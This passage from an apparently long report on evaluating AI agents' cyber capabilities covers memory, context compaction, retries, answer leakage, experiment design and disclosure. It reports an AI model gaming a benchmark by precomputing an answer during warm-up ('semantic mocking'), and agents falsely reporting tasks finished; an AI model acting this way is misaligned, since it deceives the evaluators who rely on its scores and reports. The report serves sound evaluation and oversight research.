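where π gives the model's probabilities and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. *D* is zero if the model acts exactly as it would have with its full history. Training rewards summaries with a low *D* and also teaches the model to act, after a summary, as its full-history self would have acted. It combines these signals with the usual reward for solving the task.

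The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3.5-4B solved, averaged over four evaluations. The models with compaction had a context window of 32,000 tokens, and those without it had 128,000.

| Training | Compaction | Document search | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | Off | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| No extra training | On | 40.7 | 45.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | Off | 63.8 | 55.5 |
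| Standard reinforcement learning | On | 58.2 | 46.8 |
| RECAP | On | 62.8 | 51.1 |

On search tasks, the untrained model lost 8.5 points when it worked from summaries in a small window. After RECAP training, which used only 300 questions, it scored within a point of the model trained with the large window, a difference that could easily be chance. On software tasks, RECAP raised the score but left it 4.4 points behind the large-window model, about the same gap as before training. Training therefore looks to have nearly eliminated the loss from working from summaries on search tasks but not on software tasks, which METR would describe as a tradeoff.

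*SuffiCE* (2026), which proposes another training method, says existing methods for learning to act and summarise together are immature and generalise poorly. Under METR's test, a failure doesn't count as spurious if the fix for it doesn't carry over to new tasks. In *SumOne*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results with a separate small summariser. It worked with several models and scaffolds without further training, and scores on search and software tasks were only 0.04 lower than with the full history.

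METR's distinction therefore still works, but the same symptom now falls into different classes for different models. Running out of context is usually a spurious failure if the agent has no compaction. Salle and colleagues' results suggest that a summary that omits important facts is still a tradeoff, because methods that hurt one model left another unaffected. A failure to compress is real if it persists after the tester has used a compaction method that suits the model and tried to improve it on practice tasks.

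### Why removing compaction can make a test unnatural

Reinforcement learning teaches a model habits that work under its training conditions. A model trained with compaction has practised working across several context windows, and some of its successes came only in the second or third. It may learn, for example, to spend the first window exploring a network and the next one attacking it. If the tester removes compaction, the run ends after the exploration, and the score reflects a model interrupted partway through its normal way of working. Li and colleagues found that learned compaction effectively enlarges the usable context window, so removing it takes away room that the model has learned to use.

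The same problem arises in reverse. *RECAP* also compares trained models that each get a fixed total of 128,000 tokens, divided into windows of different sizes. The model trained with the full window and no compaction did well under those conditions but much worse when it had to work through several smaller windows. The RECAP model scored between 60 and 63 percent on search with windows from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens.

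Training the model only to write better summaries lowered its search score by 1.5 points and raised its software score by 1.1. Training it only to act after a summary raised the scores by 2.1 and 0.3 points. Combining the two kinds of training raised them by 4.6 and 4.3. Working from summaries therefore seems to be a skill with two parts that depend on each other, and both are in the weights. A tester who replaces the model's own summaries with a generic method may interfere with that skill, even with compaction still on.

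Harding and Sharadin suggest what they call the fixed-point view, on which it makes sense to treat a feature of the scaffold as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same in every evaluation. Nearly everybody tests a model with the tokenizer it was trained with, so few people worry that the tokenizer gives it an unfair advantage. Compaction is becoming more standard for models trained to use it, but testers and products still use different methods. For now, a run without compaction is a reasonable test of a product that lacks it, but it is a poor test of what the model's weights make possible.

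### Five kinds of stored text

Whether stored text counts as elicitation depends mostly on where its information came from. Suppose an agent attacking a practice network finds a database password on turn 40 and needs it on turn 400, after the original output has left its context window.

**A blank notes file** adds storage and usually a reminder to use it. If the agent uses the password from the file on turn 400, it found the password, decided to save it and looked it up again itself. The score therefore measures the model's own ability when it has somewhere to write, which it would have on almost any computer. Providing the file is elicitation under any of the three targets, unless the test is meant to measure how well the model performs without storage.

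**A summary by the same model** adds a request for a summary and removes most of the history, but all the facts still come from the model's own work. *RECAP*'s measure, *D*, defines fairly exactly when such a summary is neutral. If *D* is zero, the agent continues just as it would have with its full history. Testers can rarely calculate *D* for closed models, and nobody can once the history exceeds the context window. A nonzero *D* isn't always bad, because a model may notice something while summarising that it had missed before, and that insight still belongs to the model. As long as the summary prompt is general, the score describes the model with that particular prompt, but a prompt that asks for "the database password and the machine it opens" contains part of the solution.

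**A summary by a stronger model** can add judgement that the tested model lacks. The stronger model may infer that the password probably opens a second machine and include this in the summary as the next step, in which case the score measures the two models together. Qian and colleagues make a similar point about scaffolds when they propose measuring the ability of the model that built a scaffold by how much the scaffold improves a weak model's performance.

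An attacker with a stronger model would often use it for the whole attack. Pairing it with a weaker model is realistic if the stronger model is too expensive to run throughout, or if it refuses to attack but will summarise a log. But the second model's role matters more than which model it is. Zhang and colleagues trained their summariser to help another model reconstruct hidden parts of the history, with a penalty for length. They didn't reward it for solving the task, so its summaries are closer to a compressed record than to advice. A weaker summariser can also lower the score, and the test then understates the main model's capability.

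**A search index of public documents** adds information from outside the run, such as a manual for the database software. Under Sharkey and colleagues' definitions, adding the index changes the system. They say that adding material on cyber offence to a retrieval database could give a system new offensive capabilities, and they recommend auditing the system again after such changes.

If attackers in the threat model have internet access, however, the index may only save the agent some searching. The score then measures what the model can do with public knowledge, which is usually what the tester wants to know. Whether this holds depends on who chose the documents. With a large general collection, the agent still has to work out which manual matters, but an index of 12 documents that all concern flaws in the practice network gives the agent some of the tester's knowledge of the answer, even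 if every document is public.

**An expert's task-specific instructions** add the plan itself. If the file says which machine to attack first and where to use the password, success shows that the model can carry out an expert's plan, not that it could have devised one. In Harding and Sharadin's simple example, a model told to output 57 whatever the question will correctly answer "What is 23 + 34?", but this doesn't show that it can add.

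They change the numbers and check whether the answer changes as it should, then change only the wording and check whether it stays the same. A cyber tester could likewise move the flaw to another machine and leave the instructions unchanged. An agent that understands the attack might notice and adapt, while one that was only following directions would get stuck. Even if the agent passed, the original score wouldn't measure the model alone, because the instructions could still have taught it the general method.

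Such a score can still be useful if the threat model includes experts. A state team may well have someone who could write the instructions, and the model might let that person attack 50 networks instead of two. The score then measures what the expert and the model can do together, so the tester would need to know how much the same expert could do without the model to find out what the model contributes.

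## What if the memory is filled in advance or carried over between attempts?

A tester can give the agent a memory that already contains useful material, or let it keep its notes from one attempt to the next. Security researchers already build agents with both. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of automated penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for a system's weaknesses), describes an agent that keeps reviews of its earlier work in a database. The agent also searches a ready-made collection of capture-the-flag techniques and reads the five most relevant passages.

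Chen and colleagues point out in their survey of long tasks that one attempt can span several sessions, so notes can outlast a session without outlasting the attempt. An agent that resumes the same attack the next morning is still on its first attempt. Testers face a harder case when an agent fails, starts again on a reset network and can read its own account of the failure.

### What can an agent get from old runs?

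*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests how well memory systems extract knowledge from many old runs. It uses 1,540 runs by web agents on a shopping site, its administration pages, a forum and a business software platform, about half of them successful. Somebody with experience of those sites could answer its 451 questions, which cover things like how a page changes after a certain action or which recurring problem blocks a task. In the larger version, the memory system reads about 500 runs, totalling about 115 million tokens, and passes at most 200,000 tokens of evidence to a small model, which answers the question.

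Without any evidence, the small model answered about 1 percent of the questions correctly. Simple retrieval raised this to about 40 percent. The best system, which keeps the runs as files and has a coding agent search them, reached 72.5 percent. The baseline is low partly because Wu and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of four leading models got wrong. Many answers appeared only in failed runs, so a memory store that keeps only successful runs would lose them.

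OpenAI's Codex, with no special adaptation, scored 69.3 percent on the same test. An attacker with a folder of old logs and an ordinary coding agent could therefore search past work nearly as well as the best purpose-built system. But the test measures recall, and an agent that remembers how a website behaves may still fail to complete tasks on it.

### Gains on new tasks

Several studies measure whether stored experience helps agents complete tasks they haven't seen before. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, let an agent build its own store of strategies. The store starts empty, and the agent works through the test tasks in order:

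1. It searches the store for strategies relevant to the new task and adds them to its instructions.
2. It attempts the task.
3. A language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the correct answer.
4. The agent writes down what worked or what to avoid, and adds this to the store for later tasks.

*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 8,000 runs on the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Two of its memory systems, Mem0 and TencentDB, also began empty and gathered notes from one task to the next. A third, MemGovern, came with a fixed collection of lessons from past software repairs. *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) also used a fixed store, built from 300 solved tasks and tested on 99 others.

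The stored material can also come from human experts. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on 87 tasks with and without skills, which are folders of instructions for a class of tasks, sometimes with scripts and reference files. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in each of these studies.

| Memory | Model | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Flash | WebArena (websites) | 40.5 | 48.8 |
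| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Pro | WebArena | 46.7 | 53.9 |
| ReasoningBank | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WebArena | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | GPT-6 Luna | SWE-bench Verified | 73.0 | 72.8 |
| TencentDB | GPT-6 Luna | SWE-bench Verified | 73.0 | 72.7 |
| MemGovern | GPT-6 Luna | SWE-bench Verified | 73.0 | 73.4 |
| REM | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-ContextBench Lite (software bugs) | 24.9 | 27.6 |
| Expert skills | Average of 18 set-ups | SkillsBench | 33.9 | 50.5 |

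Agents gained much more from expert-written skills than from experience on earlier software tasks. With these skills, scores on the seven cybersecurity tasks in SkillsBench rose from 29.5 to 48.4 percent. When three of the agents wrote their own skills before starting, they scored 8 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, partly because some of their advice was confidently wrong. The gain from expert-written skills is probably somewhat inflated because SkillsBench excluded candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

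The gains may be larger on WebArena than on software tasks because many WebArena tasks use the same few websites, so a lesson about one page is soon useful again. Model strength may also matter. ReasoningBank raised the SWE-bench Verified scores of two older models, from 34.2 to 38.8 percent and from 54.0 to 57.4 percent. But when Chen and colleagues tried their store with five models, the two strongest did worse under every memory condition, by 2 to 9 points. Chen and colleagues ran each of these comparisons only once, but they suggest that another agent's solution can distract a model that would have found the bug anyway.

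Agents also ignored most of what they retrieved. In the 8,000 runs, Xu and colleagues found that most retrieved entries were irrelevant to the task, and that agents left more than half of the relevant ones unused. Acting on an entry helped the agent in 421 cases, hurt it in 16, and had no effect or an unclear one in the other 277. Retrieval could therefore matter more for models that are better at picking out useful entries.

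A memory store can get worse as an agent adds experience to it. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) reports gains of 8 to 20 points with its own method on tasks kept out of the store, but ReasoningBank's score on such tasks first rose and then fell as the store grew. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more sudden failure in an agent that rewrote its whole store after every task. One rewrite shrank the store from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent reached with no store. The paper's own method avoids this by adding and editing short entries one at a time.

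In small studies, noise can easily be mistaken for learning. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 19 percent of coding tasks changed outcome between two identical runs without memory. On 50 tasks, that is nine or ten changes. If each is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the total score would typically shift by about three tasks, or 6 points, with no change to the agent. REM's gain of 2.7 points across three runs of 99 tasks was not statistically significant.

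### Gains on repeated tasks

An agent that returns to the same task has an advantage because all its notes are about that task. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of gain with seven models on AI research and engineering tasks, scored from 0 to 1.

In the same-task comparison, they stopped each run near its midpoint and continued it in two ways. One agent kept its history and notes. The other got the half-finished solution with all code comments removed, and no history or notes. The agent that kept its history and notes wrote a better next version for six of the seven models, by 0.036 to 0.145 points, and a slightly worse one (by 0.013) for the seventh. In the new-task comparison, each model wrote a page of lessons from a task it had solved, then used them on other tasks in the same category. The effect on average scores ranged from a gain of 0.093 to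 a loss of 0.017.

The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because one measures a single revision and the other a whole run. The same-task figures also leave out a large advantage of carrying work over, because both agents received the half-finished solution. A tester who keeps an agent's folder between attempts may carry over working attack code as well as lessons.

Studies of full retries find smaller benefits. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) examined 181 failed attempts to fix real software bugs. A second attempt without memory fixed 29.8 percent of them. Agents given some record of the failure fixed 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points more, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

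*VRL-Bench* (2026) shows why testers need to compare retries with memory to retries without it. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, had five tries at each of 100 research questions. With notes on its earlier failures, it had answered 49 percent by the fifth try. Without notes, it went from 36 percent on the first try to 50 percent by the fifth. A tester who compared the fifth try with notes to the first try would credit memory with a 13-point gain that came entirely from retrying.

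Notes on failures can also stop changing. *Honest Lying* (2026) calls an agent's memory "frozen" when at least half of its notes after the first are near-duplicates of earlier ones. Such an agent has little new to learn from, however many attempts it makes.

### Ten attempts, with and without notes

Testers usually run a task several times and treat the runs as independent, each with the same chance of success. If that chance is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

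1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.05 and ten attempts, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

Now suppose that the agent keeps its notes and that each failure teaches it enough to add three percentage points to its chance on the next attempt. The second attempt succeeds 8 percent of the time, the third 11 percent and the tenth 32 percent. The chance that all ten fail is

0.95 × 0.92 × 0.89 × 0.86 × 0.83 × 0.80 × 0.77 × 0.74 × 0.71 × 0.68 ≈ 0.12,

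so the chance of at least one success is about 88 percent. An agent without notes would need about 41 attempts to do as well.

Notes can also lower the chance of success. Suppose instead that after the first failure the agent notes a mistaken conclusion, such as "the web server is not vulnerable", and that this halves the chance of success on every later attempt to 2.5 percent. The table compares the three cases.

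| Attempts so far | No carried-over notes | Each failure adds 3 points | A misleading note halves later chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 22% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 44% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 88% | 24% |

The agent is equally capable on its first attempt in all three cases, so running the task once can't distinguish them. A single success rate also doesn't describe ten linked attempts well. The chances in the second column average 18.5 percent, far above the chance on the first attempt and far below the chance on the last.

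The ten attempts are also only one observation of a series, because a lucky discovery or a bad note early on affects every later attempt. To estimate the 88 percent, a tester would have to repeat the whole series many times, each time starting with an empty store. Twenty series would take up to 200 runs and still leave a standard error of about 7 points.

The three-point gain is made up, and none of the retry studies above shows steady learning over ten attempts. The software repair results are compatible with a gain of that size after one failure, but also with no gain. It would be wrong to scale up a single-attempt score by assuming that agents learn at this rate, or to assume that they learn nothing. The tester can find out how much they learn only by letting notes carry over in some runs.

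### An attacker learns too, but the target may change

The case for carrying notes over between attempts is that real attackers do so, as the espionage group GTG-10007 did. A test that wipes the agent's memory after every failure therefore models an attacker who keeps nothing from failed attempts, and a result of 40 percent would badly understate the danger if the true figure were 88 percent. Attackers can also practise in private. Someone who wants to break into a common software product can install a copy, attack it, restore it and try again, just as a tester does.

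The case against carrying memory over between attempts is that a practice network resets to the same state each time, which a real network usually doesn't do. If the agent finds an administrator's password on the first attempt, it can start the second by using that password. Ten such attempts amount to one long attack in which the agent can undo its mistakes. On a real network, defenders may respond to a failed intrusion by changing the password, fixing the flaw or blocking the attacker's address, and other targets would have different passwords from the start.

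Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) show in *Experience Rot* how badly agents can do when remembered details go out of date. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail program, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, priority 1 is the highest in one version and the lowest in the other. Six models completed a task on one version, then did a similar task on either the same version or the other. A control group did only the second task.

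When the documentation didn't explain what the values meant, agents without experience succeeded 63 percent of the time. Agents with experience of the right version always succeeded, and those with experience of the wrong version succeeded 23 percent of the time. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the kind of change, while those with outdated experience succeeded in 26 to 49 percent. The agents with outdated experience rarely looked anything up, and nearly always reported that they had finished.

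A network attack might not go as badly, because the programs in this experiment accepted outdated requests without any error message. When a server rejects an old password, the agent can at least see that something has changed. Xu and colleagues' design is still useful to testers. After a series of attempts, the tester can move the agent and its notes to an altered copy of the network and compare its performance there with that of an agent without notes.

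The tester should change the details that would differ between real targets, such as passwords, addresses, machine names and the location of the valuable data. A flaw in a widely used product can stay, because it would be the same everywhere. If the experienced agent still does much better than the newcomer, it has learned something about the attack that an attacker could reuse. If its advantage disappears, it had mostly memorised the test. If it does worse than the newcomer, its notes have hurt its performance, although a more careful agent might have checked them.

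Both arguments are right about different parts of the notes, so neither 40 nor 88 percent is correct for every attacker. The 88 percent figure is fair for an attacker who practises on an exact copy of the target. The success rate on the altered copy, with whatever general lessons the agent has kept, is the relevant figure if the attacker gets only one try at an unfamiliar network.

### How answers leak through memory

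A pre-filled store may contain the answers. When Xu and colleagues audited the lessons MemGovern delivered on SWE-bench Verified, they found overlap with the original discussions of the benchmark's bugs and with details of the repairs. The leak seems to have barely helped, since MemGovern scored only 0.4 points higher than the run without memory, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But a leak could still matter in a dangerous capability test, where one password could be enough to complete an attack.

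Evaluators can check the memory store by comparing it with the solutions before the test. The SkillsBench filter, for example, rejects any skill that contains file names, commands or expected outputs specific to a test task. Automatic filters can miss a paraphrase, so Li and colleagues also had people review each submission. Memories from similar tasks are harder to screen for. In REM's test, the most relevant stored run always came from the same software project as the new task, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how closely the old fix resembled the new one.

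An agent can also use notes to carry answers from one test task to another. Suppose one person built 20 practice networks and used the same weak password in several of them. An agent that writes down the password on the third network can skip much of the work on the ninth. ReasoningBank, Mem0 and TencentDB all carry notes through the test like this. This is a legitimate way to study how an agent improves on the job, but it makes each score depend on the order of the tasks, and the results are no longer independent.

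A fresh store for every task, which is Inspect's default, prevents this. A fresh copy of the whole environment also removes notes that the agent has hidden in other files. If the tester wants the agent to have experience, the agent can gain it on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested one version of their method that learns only from training tasks and another that keeps learning during the test. *Memory Tax* (2026) uses the stricter design in all its experiments on task experience, so agents build the store on training tasks and can't change it during the test. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), which tests agents in the game Minecraft, adds a digital fingerprint of the store so that others can confirm which version an agent used.

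Even with separate tasks, an agent can carry over a way to exploit the scoring. In the AI research experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded a trick it called "semantic mocking" as a lesson from one task. On a later task, which asked it to speed up a standard calculation, it computed the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test. Its best score rose by 0.620 although the calculation was no faster. Li and colleagues caught this by examining the agent's actions. Testers would not have caught it with held-out tasks that used the same kind of scoring, so they need to read the stored lessons as well as the transcripts.

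Retrieval from the web creates a different problem, because the agent may find published solutions to capture-the-flag exercises and benchmarks. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on real software, recommends removing sources of leaked data and giving agents clear rules. Testers can use unpublished tasks or restrict the agent to documents that predate the task. They can also log every search and repeat any successful run without the documents that gave away the solution. Blocking too much makes the test less realistic, since real attackers can read published exploits too.

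A memory store can fit the test too well even if it contains no answers, if its designer kept adjusting it until the score rose. *Skill∞* (2026) reports that automatically optimised skills reached 60.7 percent on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4 percent for human-written skills and 45.5 percent for no skills. Part of such a gain may not carry over to other tasks. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 improve an agent's standing instructions and scaffold, using three tasks for practice. Average scores rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on others of the same type, with no clear gain on unrelated tasks.

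The usual rule of keeping tuning tasks separate from final tasks therefore applies to memory stores too. REM's designers followed it when they chose their record format using nine runs, none of them on test tasks. The final test should also include kinds of task that were not used in tuning. If the three practice tasks above had also served as the final test, the measured gain would have been twice the gain on similar tasks.

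## How should an evaluation with memory be designed and reported?

A tester has to vary both memory and the token budget to separate their effects. None of the cyber studies described earlier did this, but the design is simple enough for a team that already runs long tests.

### Crossing memory with token budget

The tester runs the same model on the same tasks in three conditions:

1. **No compaction.** An attempt ends when the context window fills. The scaffold then resets everything and starts a fresh attempt, with no record of the last one, until the agent succeeds or the run's total budget is gone.
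2. **Default compaction.** The scaffold summarises the history with a common, unmodified setting. The agent can write ordinary files but has no memory tool.
3. **Best memory set-up.** Beforehand, the tester tries several combinations of compaction, clearing and notes on separate development tasks, picks the one that works best for this model and freezes it. The memory starts empty.

Everything else stays fixed, including the tools, what the agent knows about its budget, and whether it learns that an answer is wrong. The rules of the exercise go in the standing instructions so that they can't be lost in a summary.

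One set of runs per condition can cover every budget. The tester can run each condition to the largest budget, say 50 million tokens, and count how many runs had succeeded by 2.5 million and 10 million, as McFadyen and colleagues did. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, describes budget comparisons as most credible when researchers apply the lower limit afterwards to the same completed run. An agent that knows it has few tokens may plan differently, so a small batch of runs with a 2.5-million-token limit enforced from the start is a useful check.

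The largest token budget should suit the length of the tasks. UK AISI estimates that agents need thousands of tokens for work that a person finishes in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. The institute is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as its budget grows.

The table shows invented results, as the percentage of runs that succeed.

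| Condition | 2.5 million tokens | 10 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction, first attempt only | 20 | 26 | 26 |
| No compaction, with fresh attempts | 20 | 29 | 36 |
| Default compaction | 20 | 31 | 45 |
| Best memory set-up | 20 | 33 | 52 |

Only part of the 32-point gain from the top left cell to the bottom right cell comes from memory, though a tester who compared only those two cells might credit memory with all of it. At 50 million tokens, spending leftover tokens on fresh attempts adds 10 points between the first and second rows. Continuing from a summary instead of starting again adds 9 points between the second and third rows. Choosing a better memory set-up adds the last 7 points, which matter only for actors who could make that choice too. At 2.5 million tokens, the conditions score the same because few runs have filled the context window.

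To test whether the content of the summaries matters, the tester could add a condition that drops the oldest messages at the point where compaction would otherwise occur. A model with a million-token window may never fill it. Compaction then helps mainly by reducing the number of tokens used per turn, so the tester should record the number of turns as well as tokens.

### Keeping notes out of the no-memory condition

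Without compaction, notes in files matter mainly if they carry over to the next attempt. The tester therefore has to restore both the agent's machine and the practice network from clean copies between attempts, since an agent that has broken into a server on the network can leave files there.

With default compaction, some models will keep notes in ordinary files. In UK AISI's study of 6,390 cyber transcripts, three models built up Python scripts over many turns and wrote their reasoning in the comments. Forbidding this would make the test less realistic, so it is better to allow it and log which files the agent reopens after each compaction. The performance gap between default compaction and the best set-up then measures what the extra memory adds beyond ordinary files.

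To measure what those improvised notes contribute, a tester can copy a run at the moment of compaction, then continue one copy with all files intact and the other with text notes and code comments removed. The agent might also have hidden information in file names or program output, which would remain in both copies, so the difference in results probably understates the notes' contribution.

### How many runs?

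The usual calculation for comparing two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, gives the number of runs needed in each condition:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level, which is a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 5 to 30 percent, the term in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.21 = 0.2575, and *n* is 7.85 × 0.2575 / 0.0625, or about 32.3, which rounds up to 33. The table uses about $10 per run, the average that UK AISI reported for its 50-million-token limit.

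| Rise in success rate | Runs per condition | Cost of two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 30% | 33 | $660 |
| 20% to 40% | 79 | $1,580 |
| 40% to 50% | 385 | $7,700 |

Small effects therefore take many more runs to detect than large ones. The formula is rough for small samples, since 33 runs at 5 percent produce only one or two successes. A standard correction raises the figure in the first row to about 40 runs. UK AISI made ten attempts at its simulated 20-hour attack. With ten attempts per condition, a tester could reliably detect only a rise about as large as one from 30 to 83 percent.

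The calculation assumes that runs are independent, but five runs on the same task aren't, because an agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against treating repeated answers to one question as separate observations. On one reading benchmark with several questions per passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

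Using the same tasks in every condition helps, because differences in difficulty partly cancel out. The remaining variation comes from memory helping on some tasks and not others. Miller works through an example in which tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose we extend it to two memory conditions, and the tester runs 77 tasks five times each, for 385 runs in each condition. If the tasks' success rates in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.8, the chance of detecting a 10-point difference is about 80 percent. If the correlation is 0.5, the chance falls to about 62 percent.

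Restoring the lost power by repeating the same 77 tasks would take 20 runs of each, or 1,540 runs per condition. With 116 tasks, five runs of each would be enough, or 580 runs per condition. Adding new tasks therefore takes far fewer runs than repeating old ones, although new tasks also cost money to build. If the tester only wants to know whether memory helped on these 77 tasks, the simple formula overestimates the number of runs needed.

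Tasks can be related to each other too. Twenty practice networks built from four templates may behave more like four tasks than twenty. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that the standard corrections for grouped data understate the uncertainty when there are only a few groups.

*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) offers a usable template for the analysis. It compares three conditions on the same 15 tasks, with five repeats. It treats the task as the unit of analysis and estimates each condition's effect after allowing for task difficulty. It also adjusts for the number of tokens generated, to see whether extra computation explains the effect. That adjustment is risky when evaluating memory, because compaction changes how many tokens an agent uses. Comparing conditions at the same fixed budget avoids this problem.

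Some of the noise is unavoidable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times on 500 software tasks and found that the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied when the model always chose its most likely next token. The scaffolds never shortened the history, and the researchers left the randomness caused by compaction for future work. A small pilot is therefore the only good way to measure the noise in the memory conditions.

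The tester should set the number of runs before starting. Adding runs until a difference appears makes false positives more likely, unless the analysis corrects for checking the results repeatedly.

### Telling a memory failure from a reasoning failure

Success rates don't show why an agent failed. For a failed run in one of the compaction conditions, a reviewer can work backwards from the point where it went wrong:

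1. Identify a fact the agent needed, such as a password, and find where it first appeared. If it never appeared, the agent didn't forget it.
2. Check whether the fact was still in the model's context when it went wrong, either in the remaining history or in the summary. If it was, the failure looks like one of reasoning, or of attention to a long text.
3. If the fact was gone, check the agent's files. A fact that the agent saved but never looked up points to poor use of memory. A fact that exists nowhere points to a bad summary or a missing note.
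4. Restore the environment to just before the failure and continue several times with the fact added and several times without it. If the agent succeeds much more often with it, the missing fact probably caused the failure.

The last step is only a diagnosis, so its successes shouldn't count towards the score.

Other problems can look like forgetting. In UK AISI's transcripts, one model wavered between approaches, another got stuck repeating the same tool calls, and two became wordier and less coherent as attempts went on. But every earlier message was still in context, because each attempt ended when the context window filled and the scaffold removed only the models' hidden reasoning. Repetition after a summary is therefore weak evidence that the summary caused the repetition, unless the agent repeats itself less with its full history.

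Another model in that study refused to do the task in at least 30 percent of its attempts. It usually typed its refusal into the tool for submitting flags, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A better memory tool would not have helped with these refusals, but many of the transcripts were about 800 messages long, so a reader who checked only their length could conclude that the model had kept trying until it ran out of space.

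Nobody can read every transcript. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests sampling runs that hit a limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where an agent solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. It also suggests reading a few turns before and after an important moment. When an evaluation includes memory, the obvious moments to read around are the compactions.

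A language model can search the rest, but people have to check its accuracy. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals by keyword and missed some because models refused in so many different ways. Salle and colleagues had a model judge which rules each summary had kept, and one of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's verdicts. Agreement was high, at 0.80 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the model had marked a rule as kept when the researcher thought it was missing. A memory check with the same bias would miss some memory failures.

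These checks are affordable. UK AISI paid about £30 to search 90 transcripts for one kind of statement. At that rate, searching 1,000 transcripts would cost about £330 for each kind of statement. Runs of 50 million tokens would cost more to search, since UK AISI's runs were 2.5 million tokens.

### Safety margins for better scaffolds

Even the third condition measures only the best set-up the tester found. Someone may build a better one after the model's release, so a developer needs a margin between the measured score and the level it considers dangerous.

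Part of that margin accounts for random variation in the results. If an agent fails all 33 runs of a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 9 percent at 95 percent confidence. For results across many tasks, UK AISI estimates the uncertainty in its time horizons by repeatedly resampling both tasks and runs.

The margin for future scaffolds is much harder to estimate. One method expresses the gain from elicitation as an equivalent increase in training compute, which UK AISI puts at between five and twenty times. If a developer retests its models after every fourfold increase in compute, the margin would be between one and slightly more than two such steps. But the range covers every kind of elicitation, from prompts to groups of agents, and nobody has shown that it holds for memory or for current models. Developers also can't tell from it how many points to add to a cyber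 score.

A second method is to rerun an old model with today's scaffolds and compare the result with its score at release. This measures the gain from better scaffolds that a margin should cover, but only for a model that is out of date. Newer models gain more from long runs, so their margins may need to be larger.

The crossed design gives a third estimate, the gap between default compaction and the best set-up. If a few weeks of work on development tasks added 7 points, outsiders with a year might well add more. The gap indicates how sensitive the model is to memory, but not how large the gains could get.

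Results from scaffold changes in general vary too much to set a margin from them, ranging from no clear gain to 42 points in the comparisons described earlier. Any single margin is therefore mostly a judgement, and the developer should report it separately from the measured score. It would also help to name a trigger for retesting, such as a new public scaffold that beats the old best set-up by 5 points on the development tasks.

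### What to disclose

Readers can't interpret a score without knowing what memory the agent had. The table lists what a report should state. Its example entries are invented and describe a condition with default compaction.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory type | Every method in use, and whether the agent could write files | Self-written summaries; ordinary files; no memory tool |
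| Summary prompt | The exact text, who writes the summary and what stays word for word | Software's standard prompt; same model; instructions kept |
| Trigger | The history length that starts compaction, and the window size | 130,000 of 200,000 tokens |
| Starting contents | Anything in memory before the first turn, and who wrote it | Empty |
| Budget | Token, turn, time and cost limits, and whether rereading counts | 50 million tokens, counting every reread |
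| Resets | When the tester wipes memory, files and the target | Before every run |
| Selection | How many set-ups the tester tried, and on which tasks | None; standard settings |
| Endings | How often runs succeeded, hit a limit or gave up | 45% solved, 40% out of tokens, 15% gave up |

If the memory starts with anything in it, the report should also describe the checks for leaked answers. The memory's starting contents and resets matter most for telling whether a success came from a fresh attempt.

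Evaluators often don't report how runs ended, although this can change what a score means. In McFadyen and colleagues' Terminal-Bench runs without feedback, 34.5 percent used up the whole token budget. On FrontierMath, 5.8 percent did, and the rest stopped because the agent kept giving the same answer. A larger budget could therefore help more of the Terminal-Bench runs than the FrontierMath runs.

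Current practice falls short of this list. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, accepts some published cyber scores as legitimate upper bounds for decisions about risk, but notes that they omit the token and turn budgets, scaffold and sampling details needed to reconstruct them. UK AISI also asks evaluators to publish the results of their transcript checks so that readers can rule out hidden faults.

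### Cost, comparability and misuse

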